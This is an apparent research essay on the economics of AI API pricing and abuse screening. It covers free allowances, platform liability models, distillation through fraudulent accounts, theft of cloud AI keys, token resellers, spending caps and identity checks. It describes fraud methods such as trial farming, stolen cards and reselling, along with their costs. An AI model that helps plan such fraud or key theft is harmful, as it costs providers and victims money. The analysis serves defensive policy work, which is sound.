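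Rate limits that rise with an account's age and spending are a form of dues, because newcomers get limited access at first. A generous free allowance works against this by giving newcomers something valuable on the first day. Suppose opening an account costs an abuser 20 cents, mostly for a phone number, and the free tokens resell for 10 cents a day. He makes a profit if the account stays open for more than two days. Halving the allowance would give the provider four days to find him before he breaks even, but it would also halve the free tokens honest developers get.

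A joining fee could replace the dues, but a dollar matters more to some people than to others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. A provider would face the same difficulty with a fee meant to stop both a bored teenager and a company collecting answers for distillation. OpenAI's $5 minimum purchase is a weaker deterrent than a fee because it buys $5 of use, and an abuser who spends the balance before being banned loses nothing.

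Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that limits each person to one name per community without revealing who that person is. Someone still has to check real identities before issuing certificates, but several providers could share the cost.

### Why platforms rarely pay people to join

In the earlier example, a platform whose developers cost nothing to serve earned the most by paying each of them $1.25 a month, but this was only $1,250 more than it earned by giving them free access. If the payment also attracts 1,000 people who will never build anything, paying them costs the platform $1,250 a month, which cancels the gain.

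Amelio and Jullien (2007), in *Tying and Freebies in Two-Sided Markets*, explain why prices often stop at zero, using a model in which the platform cannot distinguish the people it wants from a large population that has no use for the service. The others have no reason to sign up at a price of zero, but they do sign up once the platform pays people to join. Reisinger (2010), in *Unique Equilibrium in Two-Part Tariff Competition between Two-Sided Platforms*, finds a similar pressure towards negative prices when platforms compete. The group that uses only one platform often pays a negative fee per transaction, or nothing if negative fees are impossible. Credit card companies can pay their users because cash-back, which Rochet and Tirole treat as a negative price, goes only to people who buy something with the card.

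A platform can also offer a gift that only the intended group wants. Amelio and Jullien's example is free parking at a shopping centre, which is of little use to anyone not planning to shop. They find that when a monopoly platform uses such gifts in place of a price below zero, more people join on both sides and consumers benefit.

Once free tokens have a resale value, they attract the same people that a cash payment would. Many people want to use a model, so even someone who has nothing to ask one can profit from a free account by passing other people's requests through it and charging them for access.

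Free tokens may be worth more to a fraudster than they cost the provider. If serving tokens costs 15% of the list price, as it does on average for Anthropic's customers, an allowance that costs the provider 50 cents has a list price of $3.33. A fraudster who resells it for half that price makes $1.67. The provider also loses sales if the buyers would otherwise have paid it for tokens. Technical support and training are more like free parking, because a developer cannot easily resell them.

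### What abuse costs a provider that subsidises

The argument so far suggests that a provider with low prices will attract more abusers and check them less, but it leaves out how much those abusers cost the provider. In the main example, the platform charges developers $1.50 a month, although each costs $4 to serve, and makes a $50,000 profit. Now suppose that one developer account in five is abusive. Abusive accounts are worth nothing to end users and cost the platform an extra $5 a month each, but they respond to the price as other accounts do.

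The average developer account then costs $5 to serve, and each end user values a thousand more accounts at 80 cents instead of $1. Armstrong's rule gives a new developer price of 5 − 5.60 + 4 = $3.40. The platform keeps 4,000 developer accounts, 800 of them abusive, and 7,000 end users, who pay $8.20. Its profit falls to $37,000. In this example, weak screening raises the price for honest developers by $1.90, which removes most of the benefit of cheap access.

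A platform that has to charge developers their full average cost also suffers, but less.

| Monthly profit | Platform that subsidises developers | Platform that charges developers what they cost |
|---|---|---|
| No abusers | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| One account in five abusive, no screening | $37,000 | $34,700 |
| The same applicants, with all abusers blocked at no cost | $43,000 | $40,000 |

The subsidy brings in more accounts, and with them more abusers, so abuse costs the subsidising platform $13,000 and the other platform about $10,300. The larger loss gives the subsidising platform a stronger reason to screen.

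The subsidising platform has only slightly more reason to screen, though. Even perfect screening cannot recover the whole loss, because blocking an abuser does not replace him with an honest developer. Perfect screening is worth about $6,000 a month to the subsidising platform and $5,300 to the other.

A provider that subsidises developers should be willing to spend more on checks that run unseen in the background, but be more reluctant to ask for documents. The subsidising platform can afford to spend about $1.17 a month per applicant on perfect screening, while the other can afford only 80 cents because it has to add the cost to what developers pay. But the subsidising platform has more to lose from putting off honest developers. A free check that blocked every abuser would stop being worthwhile for that platform if 26% of honest developers gave up, compared with 31% for the other platform.

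The assumption that a fifth of accounts are abusive at any price favours the subsidy. If charging the full cost halved the abusers' share, the platform without a subsidy would earn about $39,300, more than the subsidising platform earns without screening. A provider that cannot screen cheaply might therefore do better to raise its price. This depends on how much a higher price deters abusers compared with honest developers, which the example does not show.

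### Harm that other people bear

None of these sums includes the harm to victims of misuse. Suppose each abusive account causes $50 of damage a month to people who have no dealings with the platform. The 800 abusive accounts on the subsidising platform cause $40,000 of damage a month, more than its profit. The platform would not buy perfect screening for $10,000 a month, because it would gain only $6,000 from it.

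A subsidy can also increase harm without weakening screening. The platform that charges full cost has about 460 abusive accounts, which cause about $23,000 of damage. Subsidising developers adds $2,300 to profit and about $17,000 to the damage, even though neither platform screens anyone. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) makes the same point about platforms that earn money from advertising or data, where more users bring more revenue but also increase the harm to society.

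Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, ask when a platform would voluntarily keep out harmful firms. In their basic model, a platform charges firms for access to its users. It can discourage harmful firms by raising the price, or spend money on finding and blocking them. Suppose a safe firm gains $10 a month from access, while a harmful one gains $14 and causes $50 of harm on average. If no firm has to pay for the harm, the platform charges $10. A higher price would drive away the safe firms first, so it can't screen out the harmful ones. If courts made harmful firms pay more than $4 a month on average, access would be worth less to them than to safe firms, and a high price could keep them out.

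As long as a criminal gang is unlikely to get caught, raising token prices would drive away students who are experimenting with a chatbot but not the gang, so it may do little to reduce harm.

Without liability, the platform in this example does not look for harmful firms either, because each one pays it $10. Hua and Spier leave out the cost of serving a firm. If that cost were $12, the platform would lose $2 a month on every harmful firm and would want to remove those it could find cheaply. Below-cost pricing therefore gives a provider a small financial reason to remove harmful users, whereas banning one who pays well above cost means giving up profit. The provider knows more about its paying customers than about its free users, but it has less to gain from banning a harmful paying customer than a harmful free user.

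A platform may have more reason to prevent harm to its own customers, because they may pay less or leave. Hua and Spier extend their model to shops where buyers can refuse a purchase. If buyers can see how carefully the platform checks sellers, and take all the harm into account, the platform has enough reason to check without being held liable. If buyers ignore the harm, or if it falls on someone else, the platform has as little reason to check as before.

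### Keeping out developers who would pay

Some platforms turn away paying members. Console makers put security chips in their machines to exclude game developers who would pay royalties, and Apple rejects some iPhone applications. Hagiu (2009), in *Quantity vs. Quality and Exclusion by Two-Sided Platforms*, explains this with a model in which one group cares about the average quality of the other group as well as its size. Exclusion is more likely to be profitable when that group cares a lot about quality and little about having fewer members to choose from.

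By this argument, a provider has good reason to screen the applications inside its chat assistant. If a third of them were useless or fraudulent, people might stop trying new ones. The argument applies less well to a plain API, because the letting agents in the earlier example can't see the average quality of OpenAI's other developers and have no reason to care about it. A provider would therefore probably check applications in its own store more strictly than developers who only buy tokens.

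Quality here means quality to the platform's users, and some of them want things that hurt other people. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) describes a marketplace that has to decide whether to remove cheap copies that infringe other sellers' rights. Buyers know what they are getting and like the low prices. The marketplace may choose not to look for copies even if looking is free, because copies attract buyers and competition from them keeps prices down. An application that writes fake product reviews could be similar. The developer sells it to satisfied users, the provider sells tokens to the developer, and the people misled by the reviews are not party to either sale.

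### Which misuse should a provider screen hardest?

If providers cared only about profit, their screening would depend on who bears the loss.

| Misuse | Who bears most of the loss? | Predicted screening |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that use up free allowances | The provider | Strong |
| Illicit distillation | The provider, which may face a stronger competitor | Strong |
| Use of a stolen API key | The key's owner, unless the provider refunds the bill | Stronger if the provider gives refunds |
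| An application that cheats its own end users | End users | Stronger if they know which provider is behind it |
| Scams or attacks from a free account | Outsiders, though the provider pays for the computing | Moderate |
| Scams or attacks from a paying account | Outsiders | Weak |

The prediction is about screening effort relative to harm, so it would not be refuted by some screening against scams or a few gaps in the defences against fraud. Some checks also serve several purposes. A phone code that makes fake accounts more expensive also hinders scammers who need many of them. By protecting its own money, a provider may therefore also reduce harm to outsiders, especially where the harm depends on large numbers of free accounts. Such checks do much less to reduce harm caused by a single paying customer.

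Providers already screen more than the table predicts in some areas. OpenAI, for example, runs extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests. The people who run these companies may care about the victims, a motive the models leave out. Reputation and the law could also make the provider bear part of a loss that would otherwise fall on others.

### Reputation and the law

A platform may police itself because users would leave if it became known for abuse. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, expect this to work best when customers come back often, and warn that the threat to leave is less credible when a platform is dominant or switching is hard. Most of the developers in Kim's study stayed with their provider when it retired a model, which suggests that many would also stay if its other customers did some harm.

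Reputational damage also depends on outsiders finding out which model an abuser used. Someone who receives a convincing fraudulent letter will rarely know that a model wrote it, let alone which one. A biological attack would lead to a long investigation, and a provider whose model was found to have helped could lose its business. Concern for reputation therefore gives providers more reason to guard against rare disasters than against common frauds, even if the frauds do more damage in an ordinary year. This could explain the special checks on biology, but so could concern about the catastrophe itself.

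The law can make a provider pay for harm even when its customers don't care. In Hua and Spier's model, liability gives the platform a reason to look for harmful firms once the expected damages exceed what those firms pay for access. With the figures used above, the platform starts looking when it expects to pay more than $10 per harmful firm. The best amount for society is $46 rather than the full $50, because the harmful firm's $4 gain after paying for access counts as a benefit in the model, and the platform ignores that gain when it blocks the firm. Few people would count a swindler's gain as a benefit, and leaving it out brings the best amount back to $50.

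Liability can also be too strict. Jeon and colleagues study a rule that exempts a marketplace from liability if it screens to a required standard and removes the copies it finds. Removing copies reduces competition for original sellers, but it also leaves buyers with fewer cheap products, and some leave. If enough buyers leave, sellers develop fewer new products, and the marketplace, buyers, original sellers and copiers are all worse off. The result depends on buyers wanting the copies, so it does not apply to malware. It might apply to a rule that required identity documents from every developer, if many honest developers gave up and end users lost the applications those developers would have built.

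A badly designed rule may even discourage screening. The European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000 protected platforms from liability for illegal content they did not know about, but did not protect platforms that searched for it in good faith. Lefouili and Madio report the objection that this discouraged platforms from searching.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Its protection is less clear for an AI provider, whose own model writes the answers. Courts have disagreed about Amazon's responsibility for goods that other companies sell on its site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that Amazon was not the seller and so not strictly liable, but a California court held it liable in 2021 for a hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the customer. The California court reasoned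 that Amazon was well placed to prevent accidents at a reasonable cost. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics no longer justifies a broad shield, partly because platforms can profit from bad actors and now have automated tools to detect them.

AI providers already have such tools, which strengthens the case for holding them responsible. But a claim would be harder to prove than in the hoverboard case, where the buyer knew which site had sold the product. A scam victim would have to find out which model the scammer used and then show that its provider could have stopped the scam. Unless providers keep records that let investigators trace harmful answers, the expected damages may be too small to change how providers screen.

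## What do reported cases of abuse say about the price of access?

Cases published by providers and security companies show that abusers get access to AI models through free or discounted programmes, through ordinary paid accounts, and by stealing access that somebody else pays for. If low prices were the main reason for abuse, most abusers would come through the free and discounted programmes, but there are too few published cases to show how often abusers use each route.

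### Free and discounted programmes

The closest evidence linking subsidies to abuse is Anthropic's February 2026 report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. Anthropic tightened verification for the programmes that fraudsters most often exploited, which were those for education, security research and start-ups.

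Anthropic does not say how many of the fraudulent accounts came through these programmes, or how many honest students, researchers and start-ups used them. If 12,000 fraudulent accounts came through the programmes, they would make up about 0.6% of all programme accounts if there were also two million honest members, but 19% if there were only 50,000.

The report's evidence also can't separate the effect of free tokens from that of lighter checks. Anthropic announced stricter verification rather than smaller grants, which suggests that it considered the checks the weak point.

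Price probably didn't keep these companies from buying access openly. Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese companies was a bigger obstacle. If each exchange used 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, close to the recent averages on OpenRouter, it would cost 3.2 cents at the late-2026 price of Opus 5.5, and 16 million exchanges would cost about $510,000. A company that trains its own large models could afford that even if the exchanges were ten times as long.

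The same sum is only about $21 per account, which a modest free grant could cover. But Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts, of several types. That is an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account, worth more than $100 at the same price. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, so at least some were probably paid.

Google Threat Intelligence Group drew a more direct financial link in May 2026, reporting that trial abuse helped pay for attackers' operations. It gave no amounts, so the trials could have covered most of an attacker's costs or very little.

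### Abusers with paid accounts

The attackers in Google's May report also wanted premium accounts, and some pooled several accounts to share the cost. Free access evidently did not meet all their needs. An attacker who relies on a model would lose time whenever a free account reached its limit.

Many harmful uses are cheap even at the full price. Google saw a state-sponsored group known as APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws. Ten thousand prompts at 3.2 cents each would cost $320. A tenfold price rise would bring that to $3,200, which is unlikely to stop a state-backed group. Google also studied Android malware that sends requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. Raising the price of the most powerful models would not affect an attacker who needs only a small one.

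Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The suspects include state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions, most of which could presumably pay for tokens. They used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

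Price may be one reason abusers used Opus rather than stronger models, since Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5. But the stronger models may also have been newer, harder to get or better guarded, or abusers may have found Opus good enough.

Some access that looks paid for is stolen. Anthropic's September findings on distillation involved seven Chinese AI companies and the use of fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). One campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, made 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total. At 3.2 cents each, they would have cost about $4.8 million. An abuser with a stolen card looks like a paying customer until the card's owner disputes the charge, and then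 the provider may have to return the money.

### When somebody else gets the bill

In November 2026 Google published a second report, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), on criminals who take over companies' access to AI models. It draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In some cases fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations incurred $1 million in charges before they cut off the intruders (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). In one case the intruders made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*).

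The security firm CrowdStrike also described a case from May 2026 in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a victim's cloud account, according to Business Standard (2026). That rate is about twenty times what OpenAI allows a customer who has bought $5 of use.

Free accounts could hardly supply access on this scale. In the earlier example, a monthly free allowance that cost the provider 50 cents was worth $3.33 at list price. An abuser would need about 900,000 such accounts to get $100,000 worth of tokens a day, while a single stolen login to a large company's cloud account can provide that much.

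A high price therefore seems to push some abuse towards theft instead of ending it. Doubling the price of a token doubles the victim's bill for the same use, and probably raises what a thief can charge for stolen access. Google expects criminals to favour this kind of theft over cryptojacking, in which they hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. But Google's cases don't show how much theft would fall if tokens were cheaper. Thieves might still want access that is fast, has high limits and can't be traced to them.

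Payment is also much less useful as a check, because a card or an invoice normally helps a provider identify an abuser but in these cases leads to the victim. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never used the cloud company's AI services before the intruders switched them on. The provider could mistake this for an established customer trying something new.

Rate limits that rise with a customer's spending have a similar weakness. They protect OpenAI from customers it doesn't know, but they make an established customer's key much more valuable to a thief, at least if the account holds a large balance or tops up automatically.

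### What resellers charge

Black-market prices give some evidence of what abusers pay. In one of Mandiant's cases, a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim company received a bill for almost $1 million. If each buyer used $1,000 worth of tokens a month, the reseller would have earned about 6 cents for every dollar billed to the victim.

Other resellers offer similar prices. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers in a market that mainly serves customers in mainland China. At the cheapest, the median discount from the official price was 97.8%, and at the tenth cheapest it was 94.1%. The other 39 charged more, so these discounts do not describe the whole market. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. That is under 2 cents per dollar of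 credit. (Lenhard gives 13 cents, but this seems to be the price in yuan.)

A reseller that charges 6 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens is selling them for less than they cost to produce, if Anthropic's costs of 11 to 15 cents are a guide. Someone else must be bearing part of the cost, perhaps a provider whose free trials the reseller exploits or the victim of a theft.

A heavily used subscription could also explain much of the discount. A $200 plan that yields $3,000 worth of tokens amounts to a 93% discount, without any free trial or stolen key. To reach 97.8%, the same plan would have to yield more than $9,000 worth. Lenhard lists free-trial abuse, stolen cards and disputed payments among the resellers' methods, but does not say how much each contributes. The discounts show that abusers can get tokens very cheaply, but not which of the provider's own offers they exploit.

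Resellers may also earn money by selling their customers' conversations. According to ClawBeat's summary of Anthropic's September findings, AI companies have bought transcripts from resellers. This income could allow a reseller to sell access at a loss. Nobody has published how much resellers earn this way.

A low price may also mean that the buyer is unknowingly getting less than the reseller advertised. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers and asked each the same questions as the official services. Seven of the ten cheaper resellers gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly through one of the cheaper resellers and all of them correctly through the official service.

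A difference between the two groups at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is uncertain. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the reseller substituted a cheaper model, because added instructions can change answers too. The sample also leaves out sellers without an English website or card payments, and so probably much of the market that Lenhard tracked.

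Some resellers also report more tokens than the official service does. For one question that the official service counted as 36 input tokens, three cheap resellers reported about 4,400, mostly stored text. If stored text costs a tenth of the usual price, the input would cost about 17 times as much as it should, which would cancel out a 94% discount. The extra tokens would matter less for longer requests, adding about 29% to the input cost of a 2,000-token letter. Wu and colleagues could confirm from account balances that one of the three charged for the extra tokens.

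Many people who buy model access from unofficial sellers are not criminals. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such sellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. Of 92 projects that used model APIs, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 relied on at least one unofficial seller. They attribute the demand to high prices, payment barriers and regional bans. They also tested 24 models offered by three of the sellers, and 11 failed a test that recognises a model by its characteristic answers.

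These ordinary customers make abuse harder to detect. The network of 20,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so a researcher who only wants cheap tokens may help hide a distiller.

Lower official prices could draw customers away from resellers, whereas free trials give resellers access they can sell. Suppose a developer pays a reseller $60 for tokens that officially cost $1,000, saving $940. If the provider halves its price and the reseller doesn't respond, the saving falls to $440, and she may decide that it isn't worth the risk of getting a weaker model. However, a price cut would not win back customers in countries where the provider refuses to sell, and Lenhard lists getting around regional restrictions as one of buyers' three main reasons for using resellers.

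### Cheap models for attackers

The clearest sign that the price of access affects harmful use comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

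The agency found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. AI let them search faster and more thoroughly at little cost, and basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw. The price of access may matter more to attackers like these than to a gang planning one lucrative theft. Suppose searching one company's systems costs $5 in tokens, and one search in a thousand leads to a theft worth $8,000. The attacker then takes in an average of $8 per search, for a profit of $3. If each search cost $10, he would lose $2 on average and probably stop.

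But the NCSC described black-market prices and the cost of open-weight models, not what providers charge developers. It didn't say how many attackers used resold access and how many used open-weight models, or whether the resold access came from free accounts or theft. If OpenAI or Anthropic closed every free programme, attackers could still run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider would screen their use. Closing the programmes would reduce harm only where attackers needed a stronger model and couldn't get it from a reseller at a price they would pay.

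### From cases to a rate of abuse

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The 24,000 accounts in its February report equal about 0.2% of the 11.4 million it banned in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see distillation, because the companies it accused are its competitors and it argued in the February report that their campaigns strengthen the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it supports.

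Research by the payments company Stripe, cited in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026), links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people who open several accounts. This is the nearest thing to a published rate of abuse. But Singh is a Stripe executive, and Stripe has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells tools that detect such accounts. The figure also counts sign-ups rather than people, so two fraudsters could account for 100 of 600 sign-ups. And it does not separate free trials from paid plans, or companies that train models from those that build applications on them.

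Some kinds of abuse are also much easier to detect than others. A company notices a $100,000 bill, and thousands of accounts sending similar prompts form a pattern. A swindler who pays for one account and asks for a few persuasive letters leaves neither sign. Harmful use takes up most of Anthropic's September report, in which the part on distillation starts on page 143. Yet the published figures relevant to price, such as numbers of accounts, charges to victims and resale discounts, mostly concern fraud and distillation.

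Outsiders could calculate an abuse rate for each type of access only if a provider published the number of active accounts, the number it banned for each kind of abuse, and an estimate of how many abusers it missed. The following invented figures show why all three are necessary.

| | Free tier | Credits | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 90,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Accounts banned for abuse | 900 | 300 | 100 |
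| Banned accounts as a share of all accounts | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Share of abusive accounts that the provider catches | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Abusive accounts as a share of all accounts | 2% | 12.5% | 5% |

The free tier has nine times as many bans as the paid tier but the same ban rate. After allowing for missed abusers, the paid tier's rate of abuse is more than twice the free tier's. Credits have the highest rate of abuse but account for less than a quarter of the bans.

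A provider could estimate how much abuse it misses by investigating a random sample of accounts from each tier equally thoroughly, whether or not its software had flagged them. If 2% of free accounts were abusive, a sample of 1,000 would typically contain about 20, enough to put the rate between roughly 1% and 3%. Investigators would still miss some skilled abusers. They would also need to group accounts that belong to the same person, and record separately how many tokens each group used and whether it harmed anyone outside the company.

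Even accurate abuse rates would not show that price caused the difference, because students, start-ups and large companies differ in many other ways. To separate the effect of price from that of identity checks, a provider could randomly offer some approved start-ups $100 of credits and others $500, and randomly require identity documents from half of each group. If the larger grant increased abuse only among start-ups that had not shown documents, the provider could keep the grant and require documents from everyone who receives it. The provider would have to tell applicants the amount before they decided whether to continue, because otherwise the experiment could not show whether larger grants attract more abusers.

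## Can a provider keep access cheap and still screen?

A provider can set its prices and its checks independently, and AI companies already offer all four combinations of low or high prices with light or strict checks.

| | Light checks | Strict checks |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Google's free API tier | Anthropic's free seats for research teams |
| Paid | An ordinary new API account | Anthropic's access for firms that test computer security |

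Under the offer to research teams, only the head of the group has to prove her identity, and she vouches for the rest. She takes out a Team subscription and can then add colleagues for free, or for $15 a month each on seats with higher limits. The offer lasts up to a year, according to a notice published with Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. If checking her identity costs $2 and she adds nine colleagues, the check costs 20 cents a person.

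Most responses to abuse are less tidy, because they also change how much people can use or what they pay.

### Rationing

In December 2025, developers on Google's forum reported that the free daily limit for Gemini Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, had dropped overnight from 250 requests to 20 (*Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*). Others found that the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had disappeared from the free tier (*Is Gemini-2.5-pro disabled for free-tier?*). The limit for 2.5 Pro on the first paid tier also reportedly fell, from 10,000 requests a day to 300 (*What about the paid tiers, did thay also change?*).

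The size of the cuts is uncertain. Other published figures show Flash falling only from 500 requests to 250, and 2.5 Pro keeping a free allowance of 100. Google's page on rate limits gives no daily figures for free use and refers developers to their account dashboards. When Dharshini_R asked in *Clarification on Gemini API free-tier quota reduction and paid-tier stability* whether the cut was permanent, the reply just pointed to that page.

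Abuse was at most part of the reason Google cut the free allowance. A Google employee wrote in the first thread that the company needed the computing power for newer models, and called the free tier "highly unstable and not likely to persist". Logan Kilpatrick, who managed Google's AI Studio, reportedly also cited large-scale fraud and abuse by accounts on a paid tier. Cutting the free allowance would do little to stop that fraud, though it would make up for some of the capacity those accounts had taken.

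Rationing does make free accounts less attractive to fraudsters. In the earlier example, an abuser who resells his free tokens recovers the cost of opening an account after two days. If the provider cut his allowance from 250 requests to 20, he would need 25 days.

But the founders of the letter-answering firm would need ten days instead of one to test their tool on 200 letters. One developer in the thread said he had already moved to another provider. Another welcomed the cut because he believed heavy use had made his audio transcriptions worse.

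### Spending caps

In 2026 Google began to limit how much an account can spend. In March, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps that customers can set for each project and a compulsory cap for each tier of customer. In June, Google's documentation added limits on spending within any ten-minute period, according to *Gemini API documentation updates* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026).

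| Google's tier | What the customer needs | Monthly cap | Ten-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A linked billing account | $250 | $10 |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 | $200 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 |

(Another version of Google's table gives $50 for Tier 2's ten-minute limit.)

These caps limit the damage from a stolen key without raising token prices. A thief who takes a Tier 1 key can spend $250 in a little over four hours, and then the key stops working until the next month. On Tier 3, the ten-minute limit would restrict the thief to $28,800 a day, less than a third of the $100,000 a day that Google's investigators have seen in some thefts.

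The protection has gaps where thieves have the most to gain. The monthly caps don't cover customers whom Google bills by invoice, according to Google's *Billing*, and these are probably mostly large companies. The caps also take effect about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for any usage during the delay. Whether the ten-minute limits apply depends on the customer's billing history.

Google had other reasons to introduce caps. In August 2025 a pricing error charged developers for images they had never generated, and one reported a bill of more than $70,000, according to PPC Land (2026). Some developers had also published keys for Google Maps in their websites' code, as Google had told them to. When a colleague switched on Gemini in the same project, anyone who copied the key could use Gemini at the owner's expense (dev.ua).

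Since March 2026, Google has also required some new customers to pay in advance, with a minimum of $10, and they must do so before using any promotional credit valid for Gemini. An honest developer loses little, because she gets $10 worth of tokens for her $10. An abuser who resells tokens at half price loses $5 on the purchase, so he profits only if the credit is worth more than $10. Google also gets a payment method before it gives anything away, although a stolen card would defeat this check.

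### Ending free trials

Claire Vo alone runs ChatPRD, an AI product for people who plan software. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) reports that fraud cost her tens of thousands of dollars in a year and took up almost all her engineering effort. Fraudsters farmed her free trials, resold promotional codes and passed other people's requests through her product. One connected a tool that drew computing from the product around the clock. She added business controls and software that classifies fraud as it happens, but by November 2026 she had also ended free trials for good.

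Abuse hurts a developer like Vo more than it hurts the model's provider, because she presumably pays roughly the list price for the tokens an abuser takes. Suppose an honest trial user brings in $1 of profit on average, and an abuser takes tokens with a list price of $20. With 1,000 honest users, 50 abusers wipe out the profit from the trial. If the provider ran the same trial and spent 15 cents to serve each dollar's worth of tokens, an abuser would cost it only $3, and it would take about 330 abusers to wipe out the profit. Small applications may therefore stop offering free access well before the large providers do.

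Ending the trial turns away honest people who wanted to try the product first, and it doesn't stop someone from buying a subscription and sharing it. In her summary of the episode, Vo doesn't report how many customers were lost or how much fraud remained, so her case shows that a trial can become too expensive but doesn't show that ending it is the best response.

### Identity checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have added identity checks without raising prices.

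| Check | What the company asks for | Who has to comply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Identity document and sometimes a selfie, business records, or both | Customers who want certain models, features or programmes | Those models, features or programmes |
| Anthropic's identity verification | Identity document and sometimes a live selfie; businesses add a registration number | Users whom Anthropic selects | Certain capabilities; Anthropic also uses it in routine integrity checks |
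| OpenAI's Daybreak | Proof of identity, details of the work, a secure account and legal assurances | Security workers who want fewer refusals | Models that refuse fewer security requests |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Proof of identity, a description of the work and a secure account; more evidence for riskier work | Security workers whose requests Claude blocks | Looser safeguards, in three tiers |

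OpenAI has tightened the rule on how often one person can verify. In April 2025, according to Rimjhim Singh in Business Standard, an identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days. A fraudster with one passport could therefore verify about four a year. By August 2026, OpenAI allowed each person only one account or organisation. The newer limit is close to Friedman and Resnick's proposal of one name per person. A fraudster can still pay other people to show their documents, but that costs more than a new email address.

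Anthropic began asking some users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for identity documents in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that the company has not specified which uses lead to a check. Keeping this secret makes the checks harder to avoid, but honest users can't know in advance whether they will have to show ID.

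Selective checks cost much less than checking everyone. Suppose 1,000 people join a free tier, and 50 of them are abusers who would each cost the provider $10. An honest user is worth $1 to the provider, and an identity check costs $2. Checking everyone costs $2,000 and saves at most $500. Suppose instead that software flags 60 accounts, 40 of them abusive. Checking only those costs $120 and saves $400 if it stops all 40 abusers. Even if half of the 20 honest users leave rather than complete the check, the provider comes out $270 ahead. The result depends on how accurately the software identifies abusers, who will try to learn what triggers a flag.

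Neither company reports on its verification page how much abuse the checks have prevented. A fall in abuse after April 2026 wouldn't show this either, because both companies also changed their models and detection systems during the year.

### Vetted access for security work

A defender who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous may send the same request as an attacker who wants to exploit it. A provider that knows nothing about who is asking has to refuse both or help both. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the strongest models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

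OpenAI had already begun to rely less on restricting its models and more on checking who uses them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its programme. In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained specifically for security work.

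Users approved for Daybreak Red can do much more than other users. In a test by OpenAI, the model they can access, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and only 2% for users with Daybreak Blue, because the model still refused most of the requests (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). The test does not show whether the vetting keeps attackers out, and OpenAI says that its extra identification requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" (OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*).

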